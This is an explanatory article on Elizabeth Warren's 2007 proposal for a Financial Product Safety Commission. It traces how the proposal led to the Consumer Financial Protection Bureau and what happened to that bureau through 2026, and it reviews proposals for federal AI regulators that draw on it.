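# Elizabeth Warren's Financial Product Safety Commission as a Model for Regulating AI

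## Warren's 2007 proposal for a credit safety commission

The Financial Product Safety Commission (FPSC) was a proposed United States agency that would have reviewed mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans for safety. Elizabeth Warren, then a professor at Harvard Law School, proposed it in 2007 in *Unsafe at Any Rate*, an essay in the journal *Democracy*. She modeled it on the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that sets safety standards for household goods and can recall or ban dangerous ones. Congress drew on her proposal when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010.

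The essay is about household debt, but people designing regulators for artificial intelligence still refer to it because they recognise the problems Warren described: ordinary buyers cannot inspect the product, the product changes faster than the statutes, and responsibility is split among several agencies. Warren developed the idea in a longer 2008 article with Oren Bar-Gill, a law professor at New York University. Richard Epstein, a law professor and a critic of this kind of regulation, wrote for the Hoover Institution that few academic publications had had as much direct influence on the law as that article.

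### The argument from the toaster

Warren opened by comparing consumer credit with toasters. Americans cannot buy a toaster that has a one-in-five chance of burning down the house, but in 2007 they could refinance with a mortgage that had a one-in-five chance of putting the family on the street, and the lender did not have to disclose the odds. A shop cannot raise the price of a toaster after selling it, but a card company could triple the price of the credit used to buy it, even if the customer met every term on time. Warren attributed the difference to regulation. Safety rules set a minimum standard for appliances, and manufacturers that meet it compete on price, convenience and other features buyers can see. Credit had no such standard, so lenders could make money by hiding costs.

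Warren gave no source for the one-in-five figure, and mortgages and toasters are less alike than her comparison suggests. A badly wired toaster is a fire risk whoever owns it, but whether a mortgage ends in foreclosure depends on the borrower's job and health and on house prices, as well as on the terms of the loan. Warren accepted that some people borrow foolishly, and she wanted a commission to make sure that the product itself did not cause the trouble, not to save borrowers from every bad decision. It is harder to tell a faulty product from a bad decision when the product is a loan, and her critics would raise this objection.

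Warren thought that disclosure, the standard remedy for hidden terms, had become a way of hiding them. According to the Wall Street Journal figures she cited, the typical credit card contract grew from one page in the early 1980s to more than 30 by the early 2000s. One prominent card company took 47 lines to explain how it calculated interest and then reserved the right to change any term at any time. *Protect Financial Consumers* (Warren and Tyagi, 2008), a magazine piece Warren wrote with her daughter, offered better evidence than page counts that customers were confused. It described a Federal Trade Commission study in which mortgage customers read fairly simple fixed-rate agreements. Nine in ten could not work out the up-front costs, and half could not identify the loan amount.

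Warren argued that the credit statutes Congress had already passed, mostly in the 1970s and early 1980s, were too specific. The Truth in Lending Act prescribed how a lender must state an interest rate and even the size of the type. But it did not address negative amortization, where the monthly payment does not cover the interest and the debt grows, or universal default, a term that lets a card company raise a customer's rate because of a missed payment to another creditor. The law therefore obstructed useful changes, such as better ways of informing borrowers, while allowing harmful ones. States could not fill the gap because a bank with a federal charter could base itself in South Dakota or Delaware, where the limits on interest were high or absent, and lend on those terms across the country.

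Federal bank regulators had some power over predatory lending. But the Office of Thrift Supervision, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve existed mainly to keep banks stable, and a profitable bank is usually a stable one. These agencies could therefore view a fee that hurt customers favorably because it added to bank profits.

The regulators' authority also depended on the type of lender rather than the type of loan. By Warren's figures, regulated banks and thrifts issued 23 percent of subprime mortgages in 2005. These were high-cost loans sold mostly to borrowers with weak credit. Bank holding companies, which were under a different set of federal rules, issued another 25 percent. The remaining 52 percent came from firms with no federal supervision, largely mortgage brokers and finance companies. Such a division invites regulatory arbitrage, in which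 a firm chooses its legal form or location to fall under a weaker regulator. Warren pointed to credit unions that had dissolved and reincorporated as banks for that purpose. Regulators were timid because they knew that lenders could leave. But nearly half of subprime mortgages came from lenders that did have a federal supervisor, so gaps in coverage cannot be the whole explanation, and Warren's point about the supervisors' priorities has to explain the rest.

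### The broker example

Warren's most concrete example of harm involves a mortgage broker who advertises himself as a friend who will find the best deal. A family qualifies for a 30-year fixed-rate loan at 6.5 percent, but the broker puts them into a loan at 9.5 percent because the lender pays him a fee for placing the more expensive one. The practice was legal, and Warren wrote that such fees were present in 85 to 90 percent of subprime mortgages. She also cited an estimate by Fannie Mae, the government-backed mortgage company, that half of the people sold ruinous subprime loans would have qualified for prime rates.

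She put the family's loss at "tens of thousands of dollars" without naming the size of the loan. Suppose it is $200,000. The monthly payment on a fixed-rate loan is

M = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where P is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate (the annual rate divided by 12) and n the number of payments, here 360.

| | 6.5 percent | 9.5 percent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1,264 | $1,682 | $418 |
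| Total paid over 30 years | about $455,000 | about $605,000 | about $150,000 |

Few families keep a mortgage for 30 years, but Warren's "tens of thousands" is right even for a family that sold its house after five. By then, the family would have paid about $25,000 more in instalments and would still owe about $5,000 more on the loan.

The example doesn't quite fit the toaster comparison. A 9.5 percent mortgage is not defective in itself, and for some borrowers in 2007 the rate may have been fair. The family was harmed by the way the loan was sold, because the broker had a conflict of interest they could not see. A commission that only inspected loan contracts would have approved this one. Warren expected her commission to go somewhat beyond inspecting products, by requiring uniform disclosures that would make brokers' conflicts easier to spot.

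### What the commission would do

Warren gave the FPSC four functions. It would:

- set guidelines for what lenders must disclose to consumers;
- collect and report data on how people use different financial products;
- review new products for safety;
- require changes to dangerous products before lenders could market them.

The commission would cover mortgages, credit cards and car loans, and possibly life insurance and annuities. It might ban some terms and allow others with clearer disclosure. Warren wanted it to examine card terms such as interest rate increases of more than 10 percentage points and the issuer's right to change the terms after the customer had borrowed the money. She also wanted it to promote statements showing how long it would take to pay off a balance with minimum payments. Warren and Tyagi made explicit the following year that the commission would not set prices.

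Warren briefly addressed the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator gradually comes to serve the industry it oversees. She wrote that this fear is always present, but that consumers had so little coherent protection that a commission with power to act would be better than the alternatives. She had no strong preference between a standalone commission and one inside an existing agency such as the CPSC, as long as a single body handled the reviews and considered safety from the consumer's side. Her argument is that capture would leave people no worse off than they already were. She offered no mechanism for preventing it, though one seems necessary given her own report that the financial industry had given $133 million to national political campaigns over five years.

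### What the CPSC can and cannot do

Warren wanted financial products to undergo "the same routine safety screening" that governs toasters, washing machines and child car seats. The powers of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) are much weaker than "routine safety screening" implies. They come from the U.S. Congress' *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), which set up the CPSC as an independent agency, so the president may remove its commissioners only for neglect of duty or malfeasance.

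The CPSC can issue mandatory standards, which either prescribe how a product must perform or require warnings and instructions. It must first find that the standard is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury, that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk. If a voluntary standard would reduce the risk adequately and most firms are likely to follow it, the CPSC must rely on that standard instead of issuing its own. It can ban a product only when no feasible standard would protect the public.

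The CPSC's other main powers apply to goods already on the market. A company that learns of a dangerous defect must report it immediately. After offering a hearing, the CPSC can order the company to stop selling the product, warn the public, and repair, replace or refund products already sold. For an imminent hazard, it can ask a federal court to order a recall or seize the goods.

The CPSC uses its compulsory powers sparingly. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018), counted about 40 mandatory rules and bans under the act since 1972, although the agency has jurisdiction over about 10,000 types of product. Most of the 40 date from before 1981, when Congress required the agency to defer to voluntary standards. The agency usually negotiates recalls with companies and seldom orders them.

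The act does not generally require a regulator to review evidence of a product's safety and approve it before sale. The closest requirement is certification. A manufacturer whose product falls under a CPSC rule must certify that it complies, based on the manufacturer's own reasonable testing. In 2008, the year after Warren's essay, Congress added a requirement that makers of children's products send samples to an accredited outside laboratory before sale. The laboratory only checks the product against existing rules. A product that no rule covers needs no certificate, and the CPSC does not review new kinds of products before sale to decide whether to allow them.

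Warren's commission could therefore have reviewed new loans and required changes before they reached the public, a power that its model, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, lacks. This is closer to what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines. The toaster in Warren's comparison is safe mainly because of standards, many of them written by industry, and because manufacturers face consequences for selling unsafe ones.

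The same gap affects her evidence that the model pays for itself. Warren wrote that three CPSC standards, for cigarette lighters, cribs and baby walkers, saved more than $2 billion a year, which was more than the agency had spent in its whole history. The estimate was the CPSC's own and should be discounted somewhat, but even a tenth of the claimed savings would exceed the agency's average annual budget. A more serious problem is that comparing the savings with the agency's budget leaves out what manufacturers spent to comply. All three standards also cover particular household goods, so their success is a reason to write good standards but is not evidence for or against screening new products.

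### The fuller version

Bar-Gill and Warren (2008) expanded the essay into a law review article of about a hundred pages, *Making Credit Safer*, which gave the toaster analogy a basis in economic theory. Courts enforce contracts on the assumption that informed and rational people sign only what benefits them. But if buyers cannot see a risk, they will not pay extra to have it removed. A manufacturer that spends money to remove the risk has to raise its price, and it loses those buyers to a cheaper rival. Competition, which should improve products, then discourages firms from making them safer. The same happens when a card company gives up a hidden fee and raises its visible price to make up the loss.

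They also argued that the market would not correct itself, because borrowers learn slowly, lenders gain little by educating them, and too few customers read the contract to discipline the sellers. Epstein, whom they cited as an opponent, held that the credit card market worked well and that anything beyond light regulation would raise costs for consumers.

The article also explains more sharply than the essay why existing agencies had failed. The bank regulators had authority but lacked the motivation to use it. The OCC draws its income from fees on the banks it supervises, which gives it a reason not to annoy them. When three large banks with a combined $1 trillion in assets moved to national charters in 2004 and 2005, they raised its fee revenue by 15 percent. The Federal Trade Commission had the motivation, since consumer protection was one of its central missions, but Congress had excluded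 banks from its jurisdiction.

Bar-Gill and Warren proposed a single federal regulator, which could be a new FPSC or a division of the Federal Reserve or the Federal Trade Commission. They named three critical elements. The agency would set rules in advance, so that judges did not have to improvise them after harm occurred. It would have a broad mandate instead of a list of forbidden practices. Its rules would apply to a product regardless of who issued it.

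Approval before sale is not among the three. By "ex ante regulation" they meant setting rules in advance, and they explain in a footnote that the regulator could enforce those rules either by inspecting products beforehand or by suing afterwards. In another footnote, they allow that mandatory disclosure or a published safety ranking might sometimes be enough. Warren and Tyagi, writing the same autumn, wanted the commission to "test" products before they reached consumers, but also to give lenders perhaps six months to fix a fault before it stepped in. The 2007 essay and the magazine piece offer more support for citing Warren as a precedent for licensing new products than the scholarly version does.

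### Mann's objection

In *Unsafe at Any Price?* (2009), a reply in the same law review, Ronald Mann argued that credit markets may well be imperfect, but that an agency with a broad mandate to eliminate "unsafe" products would not necessarily serve consumers in the long run. To respond effectively, it would need more than wide powers and a vague instruction. Mann saw the difficulty as "operationalizing the concept of safety", that is, defining it in a way an official could apply to a loan.

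Katherine Porter, a law professor who supported a new agency, explained the difficulty in Porter, Draut and colleagues' *Considering a Financial Product Safety Commission* (2009). Everyone agrees on what has gone wrong when a toaster catches fire, but the same adjustable-rate mortgage can have different results for different families. One family that cannot afford the payments may lose its house, while another may get through a hard couple of years because somebody takes a second job.

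Safety is not a simple notion for physical goods either. The U.S. Congress directed the CPSC to address "unreasonable risk of injury" rather than all danger, and left the agency to weigh the degree of risk against the public's need for the product and the effect of a rule on its cost and usefulness. A lawnmower that could not cut anything would be very safe, but useless. If an agency can apply such a vague standard to lawnmowers, vagueness alone is a weak reason to say that another could not do the same for loans. The CPSC does have better data, because emergency rooms report injuries to it. Nobody kept a comparable count of the damage done by loans, which is a good argument for the second of Warren's four functions.

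Bar-Gill and Warren also wanted the regulator to police features designed to "trick, trap, or otherwise fool" the people who use them, which is a narrower test than harm. An official can check for such features without predicting who will go bankrupt, by giving borrowers the contract, asking what it will cost them, and comparing their answers with the actual cost, much as the Federal Trade Commission study did.

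But the narrower test, which treats a loan as unsafe only if it tricks the borrower, would allow some dangerous loans. Suppose a mortgage has a one-in-five chance of foreclosure, and the borrower reads this in large type on the first page, understands it and signs. The mortgage would pass that test but fail the standard applied to toasters, because no warning label would get a toaster with those odds into a shop. Warren's writings support both standards, and an agency would have to choose between them under pressure from the lenders it regulated. Bar-Gill and Warren conceded that broad authority would not be enough without the motivation to use it. They called drafting a law that supplied both a central challenge, and invited specialists in administrative law to help work out the structure.

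## From the proposal to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

In March 2009 Senator Richard Durbin and Representative William Delahunt introduced bills, S. 566 and H.R. 1705, to establish the Financial Product Safety Commission that Warren had proposed. Both bills died in committee. In June the Obama administration published its own plan for a Consumer Financial Protection Agency, and Congress worked from that plan when it wrote the law it passed in July 2010.

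### What the financial crisis added

Warren later recalled that in 2007 the agency had seemed a "pipe dream". Cuaresma (2019) argued in *Commissioning the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* that only a crisis could have turned the proposal into law. In April 2007 the Bush White House still responded to calls for help with foreclosures by saying that individuals needed to make smart decisions about debt. The recession that followed eliminated about 8.7 million jobs, and by the time Obama proposed a new agency, the idea had broad public support.

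The crisis also provided evidence that bank regulators neglected borrowers, as Warren had predicted from their incentives. The Federal Reserve was a clear case. By Cuaresma's account, a 1994 statute required it to prohibit unfair and abusive mortgage practices, but it resisted writing the rules until the summer of 2008. By then, millions of people had lost their homes or fallen behind on their payments.

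The essay also could not show that bad household loans endangered anyone besides the household. Lenders had been selling their mortgages to Wall Street, which repackaged them as securities, so they had little reason to care whether a borrower could repay. When house prices fell, the losses reached investment banks, insurers and retirement funds. Protecting borrowers now looked like part of keeping banks stable, which the existing regulators already saw as their job.

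The Treasury went further and asserted that a single agency "could have acted much more quickly" and spared many people their losses. Nobody can test this claim. Low interest rates and investors' demand for mortgage securities also fed the boom, and a consumer agency would have controlled neither.

### From the administration's plan to the Dodd-Frank Act

The administration's plan did not require approval before sale. Its nearest equivalent was to let the agency define "plain vanilla" loans, with simple terms and straightforward prices, and make lenders offer them prominently alongside their other products. Lenders objected that officials would be designing their products. Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee handling the bill, dropped the idea in September 2009.

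While negotiating for Republican votes in the Senate, Christopher Dodd moved the agency inside the Federal Reserve, though the Federal Reserve would have no say over its decisions. Car dealers won an exemption for most of their lending business. Congress then created the CFPB in one part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a long statute on financial regulation.

| | Warren's proposal (2007–2008) | Dodd-Frank Act (2010) |
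|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mortgages, credit cards and car loans, possibly life insurance and annuities, whoever sells them | Most consumer financial products from banks and non-banks; insurance and most car dealers excluded |
| Review of new products before sale | Yes in the essay; optional in the law review article | None required |
| Rulemaking | Broad mandate, including bans on dangerous terms | Rules against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, after weighing costs and access to credit; no caps on interest rates |
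| Inspection of firms | Not among the commission's four functions | Regular examinations of banks with over $10 billion in assets and of many non-banks |
| Leadership | Left open | One director with a five-year term, removable only for cause |
| Funding | Left open | Transfers from the Federal Reserve up to a cap, with no annual vote in Congress |

The largest gain was broader coverage of financial firms. Seven federal agencies had shared responsibility for consumer financial protection. The Dodd-Frank Act gave most of it to the CFPB and required the bureau to enforce the law consistently, whether or not a firm was a bank. Non-bank lenders had never had a federal examiner, but the CFPB can examine mortgage, payday and private student lenders of any size, and the larger firms in other markets that it designates by rule.

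Warren had also barely discussed inspecting firms. An examiner who reads a company's files, complaints and sales scripts may find a practice that nobody could detect from the contract. Warren's essay describes one such practice, in which a broker earned more by placing a family in a costlier loan. Congress addressed it directly by forbidding lenders to pay brokers according to the rate or terms of the loan.

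Unlike the proposed commission, the CFPB does not routinely screen new products. A lender can launch a new loan without asking the bureau, which may act afterwards if the loan breaks a rule or harms people. The bureau later offered a milder, voluntary alternative to screening, in which firms could apply for a "no-action letter" stating that its staff did not intend to recommend enforcement over a described product. The first letter went in 2017 to Upstart, which used machine learning to decide whom to lend to and was already lending when it received the letter.

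Congress also used both of Warren's meanings of "unsafe". A practice is "abusive" under the act if it materially interferes with a customer's ability to understand a term, or takes unreasonable advantage of someone who does not understand the risks or cannot protect their own interests. This is close to her test of whether a product tricks people. Congress set a stricter rule for mortgages, requiring the lender to make a reasonable, good-faith determination that the borrower can repay. A family cannot waive this rule by reading a warning and signing, so it resembles the toaster standard, although each lender applies it loan by loan and no official checks the product first.

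### Evidence on borrowers and credit

The CFPB's supporters usually begin with the money it has recovered for consumers and the cases it has brought. Cuaresma, a former attorney at the bureau, cited more than 200 enforcement cases and over $12 billion in refunds and cancelled debts by early 2019. In *The CFPB*, Brown and Silberman (2026) counted about 30 enforcement actions a year from 2013 to 2024, including a joint case against Wells Fargo for opening accounts that customers had not authorized. Silberman is a former acting deputy director of the bureau. These totals don't show whether borrowers as a group ended up better off once lenders had adjusted their prices.

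The best evidence on that question comes from the Credit CARD Act of 2009, which Congress passed before the CFPB existed. The law restricted late fees, over-limit fees and rate increases on existing balances, several of the terms Warren had complained about. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) followed 160 million card accounts and compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover. The fee limits cut borrowing costs by 1.6 percent of average balances a year, and by more than 5.3 percent for customers with credit scores below 660. Card companies did not make up the loss by raising interest charges or lending less, and the limits saved consumers an estimated $11.9 billion a year.

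Epstein had predicted that anything beyond light regulation would raise costs for consumers, but in this market it did not, at least in the first few years. The law also required card statements to show what a customer would save by paying off the balance in three years, a disclosure similar to the minimum-payment one Warren wanted. The same study found that slightly more people paid the suggested amount, but overall repayments did not measurably change.

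Mortgage rules had a clearer downside. *Regulating Household Leverage* (DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon, 2020) studied the CFPB's rule implementing the ability-to-repay requirement. Lenders faced more legal risk on certain large mortgages if the borrower's debt payments exceeded 43 percent of income, so the researchers compared loans on either side of that line. Interest rates on the affected loans rose by only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, but about 15 percent of those loans were no longer made, and 20 percent of the remaining borrowers took on less debt. The researchers estimated that the same rule would have reduced defaults only slightly during the housing crisis.

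Examinations seem to have had mixed effects too. *Does CFPB Oversight Crimp Credit?*, a 2018 Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by the economists Fuster, Plosser and Vickery, compares banks above the $10 billion threshold for CFPB supervision with smaller banks. Supervised banks cut back on mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which mostly serve riskier borrowers. But their borrowers who had missed a payment or two were less likely to fall seriously behind. The Justice Department was suing large lenders over the same kind of mortgage in those years, so CFPB oversight may not explain the whole cutback in these loans.

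Critics who say the CFPB restricts credit therefore have some evidence, mainly from mortgages. Brown and Silberman accept that even a simple disclosure rule costs money and that firms pass some of the cost on to customers. They reply that people cannot compare complicated products they buy once or twice in a lifetime, even with full disclosure, and that firms can profit from this if nobody stops them. The argument over the bureau's overall effect on consumers has become partisan. In February 2026 Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, issued a report called *The Price of Gutting the CFPB*, and eight days later the White House Council of Economic Advisers issued an estimate of what the bureau had cost consumers. None of the three academic studies tested approval before sale, because the CFPB never used it.

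### Swings between directors

Lenders complain about unpredictability at least as much as about strictness, and some of the bureau's supporters agree with them. In 2017 the CFPB required payday lenders to check that customers could repay, but in 2020, under a director appointed by President Trump, it revoked the requirement before it took effect. Under Rohit Chopra, President Biden's director, the bureau became stricter again. Brown and Silberman counted 16 circulars, 11 advisory opinions and seven bulletins between 2022 and 2024, all issued without prior public comment. None was legally binding, but a firm that continued a practice the bureau had condemned did so at its own risk. Brown and Silberman also accept that some enforcement cases penalized companies for common industry practices that no earlier rule or ruling had identified as unlawful.

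Chopra's defenders pointed out that trade associations sued over virtually every binding rule he issued, often in a Texas court known to favor industry. They won injunctions against three rules, and Congress overturned two more. An agency in that position will look for tools that are harder to challenge, and the Supreme Court has long allowed agencies to develop the law through individual cases. This defense explains Chopra's choices but does less to help a lender work out what the law requires.

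Cuaresma blamed the bureau's policy reversals on its design. Neither the president nor Congress could control its single director, which made the job so valuable that each party fought to capture it, and policy changed completely with each new director. She recommended a bipartisan commission whose members would serve staggered terms and be removable only for cause. Brown and Silberman put more weight on a ruling the year after her article, which ended the director's protection from removal without cause and brought the bureau under White House control. The first sharp reversal came before that ruling, in 2017 under acting director Mick Mulvaney, so Cuaresma's explanation must be at least partly right, though the later reversals have been larger.

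### The removal and funding cases

The ruling was *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020). A California law firm refused to hand over documents the CFPB had demanded, arguing that the agency's structure was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that Congress could not shield a lone director with so much executive power from dismissal by the president. The justices left the rest of the agency in place. They also preserved *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that allowed such protection for commission members, so Cuaresma's remedy was still available.

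In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6–3 to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, which had let Congress protect members of independent commissions from being fired without cause. The case concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which Chief Justice Roberts wrote "unquestionably exercises executive power" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* cautions that the ruling directly covers only that commission, but describes similar protections at dozens of other agencies as precarious. A new AI regulator would face the same problem. The Court has treated the Federal Reserve as an exception, but this does not help the CFPB, which is part of the Federal Reserve, because *Seila Law* had already held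 that the president can remove the CFPB's director at will.

In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the CFPB's funding arrangement by seven votes to two. A payday lenders' trade group had argued that the agency violated the Constitution by drawing its money from the Federal Reserve, without annual appropriations. The Court held that Congress need only identify the source of the money and its purpose. The decision did not protect the amount, and in July 2025 Congress lowered the cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO Details CFPB Reorganization Funding Cuts and Litigation* (2026) describes the cut as a durable constraint, although the bureau's legal powers have not changed.

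### The CFPB since 2025

President Trump dismissed Chopra soon after returning to office and put his budget director, Russell Vought, in charge. *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a report by the inspector general for both the Federal Reserve and the CFPB, describes what followed. Between February 3 and April 17, 2025, the bureau's leaders ordered all staff to stop work, moved to cancel almost all of its 525 contracts and told more than 1,400 of about 1,600 employees that they would lose their jobs. Federal judges blocked the layoffs.

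Some of the damage was mundane. The bureau sent a termination notice to the contractor that ran its complaint database, and for 16 days complaints did not reach the companies concerned. The employees who would have noticed had been ordered not to work, and they did not discover the problem until March.

In October 2025 Vought said publicly that he expected to close the agency within two or three months. He did not manage it, but the CFPB that remains does much less. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report that Congress's audit office published on December 1, 2026, gives the fullest account:

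- The bureau closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases.
- It has started one new enforcement case under its new priorities, against a historical range of 8 to 56 a year.
- Its staff fell by almost 40 percent between January 2025 and July 2026, through retirements and voluntary departures.
- Its leaders now propose to cut the workforce by 67 percent, a plan still in litigation.

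The CFPB told GAO that the new priorities reduce the burden on firms and respect the limits of its legal authority. It did not answer GAO's questions about trends in supervision.

The choice of targets may matter as much as the numbers. According to Brown and Silberman, the CFPB plans to shift its examinations toward banks, and GAO found that it will give low priority to firms that states have ample authority to supervise, without specifying which firms those are. Non-bank lenders would benefit most, and bringing them under federal inspection was the 2010 act's clearest achievement. States have begun to fill the gap. Consumer Finance Monitor, an industry law blog, reports more state enforcement and a proposal for state offices with technologists who could test automated lending systems. According to the blog, most states are unlikely to adopt the proposal, which also raises the question of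 whether firms would face different demands in different states.

The bureau has had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. Mark Paoletta, its chief legal officer, became acting director in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*). Trump has nominated Brian Johnson, a deputy director during Trump's first term, for the permanent post. The Senate Banking Committee advanced the nomination in September on a party-line vote (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*). It was still before the full Senate in early December, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, urged senators to confirm him (2026, *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director*).

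### The CPSC in late 2026

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), Warren's model, had the multiple commissioners, staggered terms and protection from dismissal that Cuaresma recommended. Trump nevertheless fired three commissioners in May 2025, a district court briefly reinstated them, and a federal appeals court upheld the firings in September 2026, as reported in Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026). The CPSC regained a quorum only that month, when the second of two new commissioners took office, according to its *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

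Accounts of its work since then conflict. Acting chairman Peter Feldman claims "unprecedented enforcement results", and in October the CPSC publicized a report in which its inspector general credited the current leadership with improving management. *Demand a Stronger Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), from the testing and advocacy group Consumer Reports, found that the agency was smaller, slower and less open to the public, with important safety rules stalled or withdrawn. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an agency can pursue more violations of existing rules while writing fewer new ones. For the toaster comparison, the missing rules are more worrying, because enforcement mostly reaches a dangerous product once it is on sale, while a safety standard keeps it from being made that way.

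## Proposals that carry the model over to AI

People who propose a dedicated AI regulator rarely mention Warren's 2007 essay. Some point to the CFPB, which Congress built from her idea, and more point to older agencies such as the FDA. Warren has influenced the AI debate mainly through the CFPB and her own work as a senator. She joined the Senate in 2013 and co-sponsored a bill for a technology regulator in 2023.

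### Who cites the essay

The broadest survey of such proposals, Lenhart and Ramzanali's *Annotated Bibliography* (2026), lists more than 20 papers, books and bills that propose or analyze a new federal regulator for AI and technology companies. In their notes on the books, reports and articles, they connect one proposal to the CFPB and three to the FDA, including Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms". They do not mention Warren's essay. Each note is only about a paragraph long, so they could have left out a footnote that cites the essay, but they would probably have mentioned it if it were an author's main model.

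The proposals aimed most directly at AI follow the same pattern. When Warren and three other senators called for a new agency in 2024, they named the FDA, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration as precedents, and cited neither the CFPB nor the CPSC. The consumer group Public Citizen wants an agency that would license large language models before companies train and deploy them, but cites neither Warren nor the CFPB. Cass Sunstein names the CFPB in his 2026 proposal, but not Warren.

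AI proposals modeled on the CFPB start from a version of Warren's idea that leaves out the screening of new products.

### The Digital Democracy Agency

*Bringing Truth to the Internet* (2019), by Karen Kornbluh and Ellen Goodman, is the proposal that draws most clearly on the CFPB. It appeared in *Democracy*, the journal that had published Warren's essay 12 years earlier, and called for a Digital Democracy Agency to oversee online platforms. According to Lenhart and Ramzanali, the agency would "emulate the process design" of the CFPB. It would use open data and procedures, develop its methods from its own research and outside experts, educate users, write rules and enforce the law.

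Kornbluh and Goodman's main concern was disinformation, not AI. They wanted platforms to report on bot activity, give researchers access to data and protect users' privacy. They also wanted limits on "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they did not mean to make. These limits are the closest to Warren's proposal, since a screen that gets someone to agree to tracking by accident works much like a loan term written to trick the borrower. An official could test both by asking people what they think they have agreed to.

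Kornbluh and Goodman also proposed rules on content moderation, which have no counterpart in consumer lending and would raise free speech objections that a mortgage regulator seldom faces. Nine months later, they and a third author, writing for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, proposed a code of conduct that would cover platforms' practices but not content. By then they were also willing to let an existing agency, rather than a new board, oversee the code.

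### The Warren–Graham bill

In July 2023 Warren and Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act (S. 2597). According to Warren's office in *Warren, Bennet, Graham, Welch, Urge Leader Schumer to Support New Agency* (2024), the bill would have created a commission to regulate online platforms. The commission would have enforced the bill's provisions and issued rules to promote competition, protect privacy and consumers, and strengthen national security.

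Although both proposals call for a commission, this one would have regulated whole platforms, whereas Warren's would have reviewed individual loans and credit cards.

The bill also departed from her 2007 objection to splitting responsibility among regulators, because the new commission would have shared its jurisdiction with the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. This would have added a regulator without removing any. There is a case for sharing, though, because both existing agencies enforce competition law across the whole economy and a second agency can act when the first neglects its job.

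Warren's office described the target as "dominant digital platforms". That phrase covers Google and Meta, which run large platforms and also build AI models. It fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well, because their main products are the models themselves. If a major AI developer had fallen outside the definition, it would have been in much the same position as the mortgage companies that had no federal supervisor before the crisis.

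Six months after introducing the bill, Warren and Graham proposed it as a way to regulate AI. They joined Michael Bennet and Peter Welch, the sponsors of a similar bill, in a letter to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who had been holding forums on AI. Bennet, Welch and colleagues (2024) argued that the companies that had damaged children's mental health and users' privacy through social media now stood to profit from AI. They wrote that separate laws on privacy, security and competition would leave gaps in enforcement, and that dividing oversight among agencies would create a fragmented system that very rich companies could exploit. They also thought it would be a mistake to "fixate on AI" and ignore the industry's other harms.

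The senators made the same point about gaps that Warren made about lenders in 2007, but with less evidence. Her essay showed which lenders escaped federal supervision and how many risky loans they made. The evidence in the footnotes of the senators' letter is about social media and children's health, and they gave no example of an AI harm that went unaddressed because of a gap between agencies. Their bill would also have kept some of the fragmentation they complained about, because it provided for shared jurisdiction.

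Oddly, Warren signed a history of successful regulators that left out the CFPB, which she had inspired. The omission may have been tactical, since Graham's party had mostly opposed the agency.

Congress passed neither bill. Warren and Graham's bill, S. 2597, expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Lenhart and Ramzanali list no later version. By contrast, House members have introduced a bill to create a digital privacy agency in four successive Congresses, most recently in 2026.

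### Warren on AI in 2026

In July 2026, Warren accused AI companies of turning disputed regulatory questions into trade concessions that escape public scrutiny, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Warren accuses AI firms of using trade deals to escape oversight*. She had made a similar complaint about large technology companies in a 2023 report. The tactic she describes resembles regulatory arbitrage, but the company stays where it is and seeks a trade agreement that weakens its existing regulator.

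In a short post on November 2, Warren (2026) compared AI with water pollution. She wrote that the law does not let corporations dump chemicals into the water and hope nobody gets hurt, and that advanced AI models are "not exempt from the laws already on the books". She called on Congress to do more but did not ask for a new agency.

Some AI risks are more like pollution than like a faulty toaster. A faulty toaster mostly endangers the household that bought it, and a bad loan mostly hurts the borrower, but the victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have used the model or agreed to anything. Warren's plan for credit relied heavily on clearer contracts and informed customers, which would not help these victims.

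### Sunstein's AI Regulatory Commission

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) is the most developed recent outline that invokes the CFPB. Sunstein is a Harvard law professor who, under President Obama, ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. He cites the CFPB, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency as proof that the United States creates agencies when it needs them. He does not discuss how the CFPB has fared since its creation.

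His commission would have five members, one of them the chair, because he thinks a group deliberates better than a single head and brings in more points of view. It would have the power to:

- investigate AI companies and require regular reports from them;
- write rules, generally after considering costs and benefits;
- impose civil penalties, subject to review by the courts;
- issue emergency rules and orders against imminent or catastrophic threats.

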